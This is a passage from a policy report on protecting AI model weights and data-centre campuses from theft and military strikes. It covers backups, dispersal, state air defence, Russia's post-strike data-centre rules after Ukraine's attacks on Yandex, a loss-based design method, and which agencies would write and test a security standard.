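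### Backups and dispersal

Under the SL5 draft, each enclave for the weights stays in one building, and transfers above its data limit travel on encrypted drives. If a courier leaves the campus once a week, a strike could destroy up to seven days of training progress. Meeting the one-day limit on lost progress requires a daily courier, and each trip gives a thief another opportunity to steal the drives.

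Backups work best when staff have practised using them. UA.News' *The son of an FSB general makes a living*, which relays a BBC investigation, says Yandex regularly rehearsed shutting down sites and rerouting traffic before Ukraine struck. CNews reports that Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, credited the company's reserve capacity with keeping its services running despite the scale of the attack. But he had an interest in sounding reassuring, and users were complaining about many of those services at the time.

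Chips may take much longer to restore than weights. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reports that fire and smoke probably caused serious damage to all three Yandex supercomputers. Soot may have reached the electronics through cooling systems that use outside air. Cleaning could take months, and replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years. TechRadar's *Putin says Russian companies can now use foreign data centers* instead reports a belief that all three machines are intact and have probably been moved or are being moved. Either way, Yandex lost the use of them for a while. The imaginary company could meet its 60-day limit only by holding spare chips or arranging to borrow someone else's.

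A government can require other operators to lend computing capacity. Under the Russian decree that TechRadar describes, data-centre operators must reserve 10 per cent of their capacity for emergency government use and hand it over at 24 hours' notice. If the other operators in the imaginary country had 500,000 suitable chips, the same rule would free 50,000, a quarter of what the campus lost. Those chips would be spread over many buildings, so they would help the hospitals much more than the training run. They would also become available too late to meet the four-hour limit unless the state shortened the notice.

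The decree also lets Russian companies use data centres abroad temporarily, with the government's approval. The Digital Economic Security Lab thinks Russia is more exposed in the war than Ukraine because it kept its critical work at home while Ukraine moved its own abroad. A foreign backup would put a copy of the AI company's weights beyond the reach of missiles aimed at its own country, but the company would have to trust another government and its police.

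Dispersal goes further than backup by spreading out the working chips themselves. About two-thirds of Russia's data centres are in the Moscow region and St Petersburg, according to UA.News, so an attacker can find many targets in two places. Spreading data centres out limits what one salvo can destroy, but the country then needs more guard forces, police departments and air-defence positions.

### Government land and air defence

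Building on government land could give the campus a closed perimeter and guards with clearer legal powers than a private company's guards have. The closest published proposal is Nevo's plan for government-owned SL5 sites, modelled on the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Under that plan, only vetted people needed to operate a site could enter it.

Putting an AI facility on a government site doesn't stop hackers. An air base would be a dangerous location in a war, and a remote laboratory would be a better one. Using a government site also makes it easier for the government to take control of the weights, which may suit the government more than the company.

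Only the state can supply air defence. The Council on Foreign Relations says that governments and companies can take steps to reduce the risk of attack, but that data centres are unusually vulnerable because they are large, fixed in place and made up of integrated systems. It contrasts them with the B-1 bombers that the United States moved out of Britain in October. A data-centre campus can't be moved, so the state has to bring air defences to it.

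The Modern War Institute considers a future in which much of the economy depends on a few dozen giant computing campuses. A rich country might manage to protect that many sites with air defences, but it could hardly protect every building in a dispersed network, for which backups are more suitable. A government that plans for both layouts should decide which sites take priority.

Even on a defended campus, a large enough salvo can overwhelm the interceptors, and debris from the weapons they hit can still cause damage. The armed forces may also need the air defences elsewhere once a war starts. If the state relies on an air-defence battery to cover its share of the threat table, the agreement should specify whether the battery stays in wartime and who tells the operator if it leaves.

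### How Russia has divided the work

Russia has begun to divide these duties. The digital ministry's October 2026 recommendations sort data centres into three categories, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026). A site belongs in the most important category, K1, if damage to it would disrupt government functions for at least an hour. New K1 sites should be built underground or in bunkers. A coordination centre would connect operators with the emergency services, law enforcement and the armed forces. The measures could raise data-centre prices by up to 10 per cent.

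As The Insider describes them, the recommendations call for structures that keep servers, cooling and power working. They don't specify which weapons a bunker must resist, so an engineer can't calculate how thick its roof should be. In Kommersant's *Дата-центры переводят в защищенный режим* (2026), Anton Averyanov, who runs the Russian IT group ST IT, said that burying data centres would probably protect them from light drones, but that drones with heavier charges could get through the soil.

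The military's role is also vague. The defence ministry is working with the digital ministry on protecting data centres, but two businessmen who spoke to Kommersant disagreed about what that means. Alexei Begaev, founder of the InSeq group, expected the defence ministry to share its experience in guidance documents. Averyanov thought it could provide air defences and perhaps soldiers with hand-held launchers, but asked how many of the roughly 250 data centres it could cover. Guidance alone would leave operators to defend against drones themselves, so the ministry's role ought to be put in writing.

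Ukraine's air-defence priority for designated cloud sites is closer to an assignment of forces.

### Starting from losses

Russia defines its K1 category, with its one-hour limit, by working backwards from the loss. Comer and Young base a design method on the same idea, adapting System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which safety engineers use to find how a system's controls could fail to prevent a loss. For an AI data centre, they describe the steps of the work and a generic layout, then remove every step and feature that the work doesn't need. They define how each remaining controller (a person or machine that directs part of the process) must behave, then repeat the exercise in more detail.

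The resulting facility looks more like a factory than an ordinary data centre. Its work can tolerate delays and interruptions. It runs fixed software on custom equipment, with no networking, few people on site and tight limits on what comes in.

This method can remove a danger without predicting who would exploit it. If a facility has no network connection, an attacker would mostly need an insider or tampered equipment instead of remote access. If the work can tolerate interruption, a power cut does less harm, whether a saboteur or a storm causes it. Comer and Young also claim that executives can agree on a strategy in two days instead of two months, although their slides include no test of the finished design against an attacker.

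Applying the method to the imaginary campus shows that the original plan was wrong to put training and the hospitals' online service on one site. Training can wait a week and doesn't need customers on the network, while the hospitals need their service back within hours of an outage. Sharing a campus exposes the training halls to network attacks and the hospitals' service to missile attacks. Separating them at the start would make several rows of the threat table easier to satisfy. A planner who began with a list of attackers might well have accepted the shared campus and added controls to it, an approach that Comer and Young think has limited benefit.

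Whether the doors must hold for five minutes or fifty depends on the attackers' tools and on how far away the police are, which a constraint such as "no unauthorised removal of weights" doesn't specify. A list of losses also doesn't specify the size or equipment of a mock attack force. Fixed software may be impractical on a campus where researchers change their code every day. Comer and Young say that accurate refinement requires subject experts, and that significant departures from the standard process require a facilitator. An authority could use their method to simplify the campus, then use a threat definition to decide how strong the remaining defences must be.

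### Who would set, test and revise it

IAPS has the most specific plan for writing an American standard. It suggests that NIST's Computer Security Division draft it with CAISI, the departments of Defense and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency's AI Security Center and industry. They would start with current good practice and add protection against states in later phases. Governments could then require compliance from any company that sells them computing or seeks permission to export. This would give the standard some force without a new licensing law, but it wouldn't cover companies that neither sell computing to governments nor need export permission.

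The American Security Project wants CISA, in coordination with NIST, to write minimum standards that vary with the sensitivity of the work, the size of the site and its dependence on shared power and water. It also wants a permanent body in which the agencies for water, energy, communications and data centres map their dependencies and run joint exercises, which would help with the Aliquippa problem. The White House's July 2025 AI plan had already called for high-security data-centre standards for military and intelligence use, but the government hadn't produced them by the project's June 2026 report.

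Nevo would put the National Security Council and the White House science office in charge of coordination. His programme begins with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run models but don't train them from scratch. These sites could also house a model that proves critical to protect after it has been trained. The SL5 Task Force's requests are narrower. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legal powers to vet staff well enough.

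None of these plans makes anyone responsible for stopping a missile. An intelligence agency could write the threat assessment and NIST could write the operator's duties, but a department that commands the forces concerned must sign for the state's duties and attach a budget. If no department will sign, the table should list "nobody" for those duties, so that customers can decide whether to put their work in the facility.

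Much of the definition could be public. A hospital can't plan around a secret restoration time, and a local police chief needs to know that responding to a raid is partly the department's responsibility. The number of drones that a site can stop should be secret, because an attacker could use it to decide how many to send. Publishing the size of a hacking operation, as RAND does, reveals much less, since a foreign intelligence service already knows its own budget. Operators would need some staff with security clearances to read the secret part, and Nevo proposes speeding up clearances for key people in the industry.

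Each duty needs its own test. Nevo's quarterly government exercises would include attacks using an employee's login details, and companies would have to fix critical findings quickly. For the raid, a drill could time staff as they destroy dummy keys while the police drive to the gate. Police1 suggests rehearsing a security threat and an unexplained outage at the same time, which is harder because the people restoring the service and the people assessing the threat may need to use the same building. An outside inspector should judge the results.

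The authority should revise the definition after an incident, when the campus starts training a much more capable model, or when relations with the rival worsen. The operator can change guards, couriers and key-holders within weeks but can't move the halls or thicken their roofs that fast, so the parts of the definition that govern construction have to cover threats decades ahead. On 6 October 2026, Russia's deputy digital minister, Yevgeny Filatov, urged companies to move computing power beyond the Urals, to regions he said nobody had yet targeted, and two days later Ukraine hit the first Yandex site.
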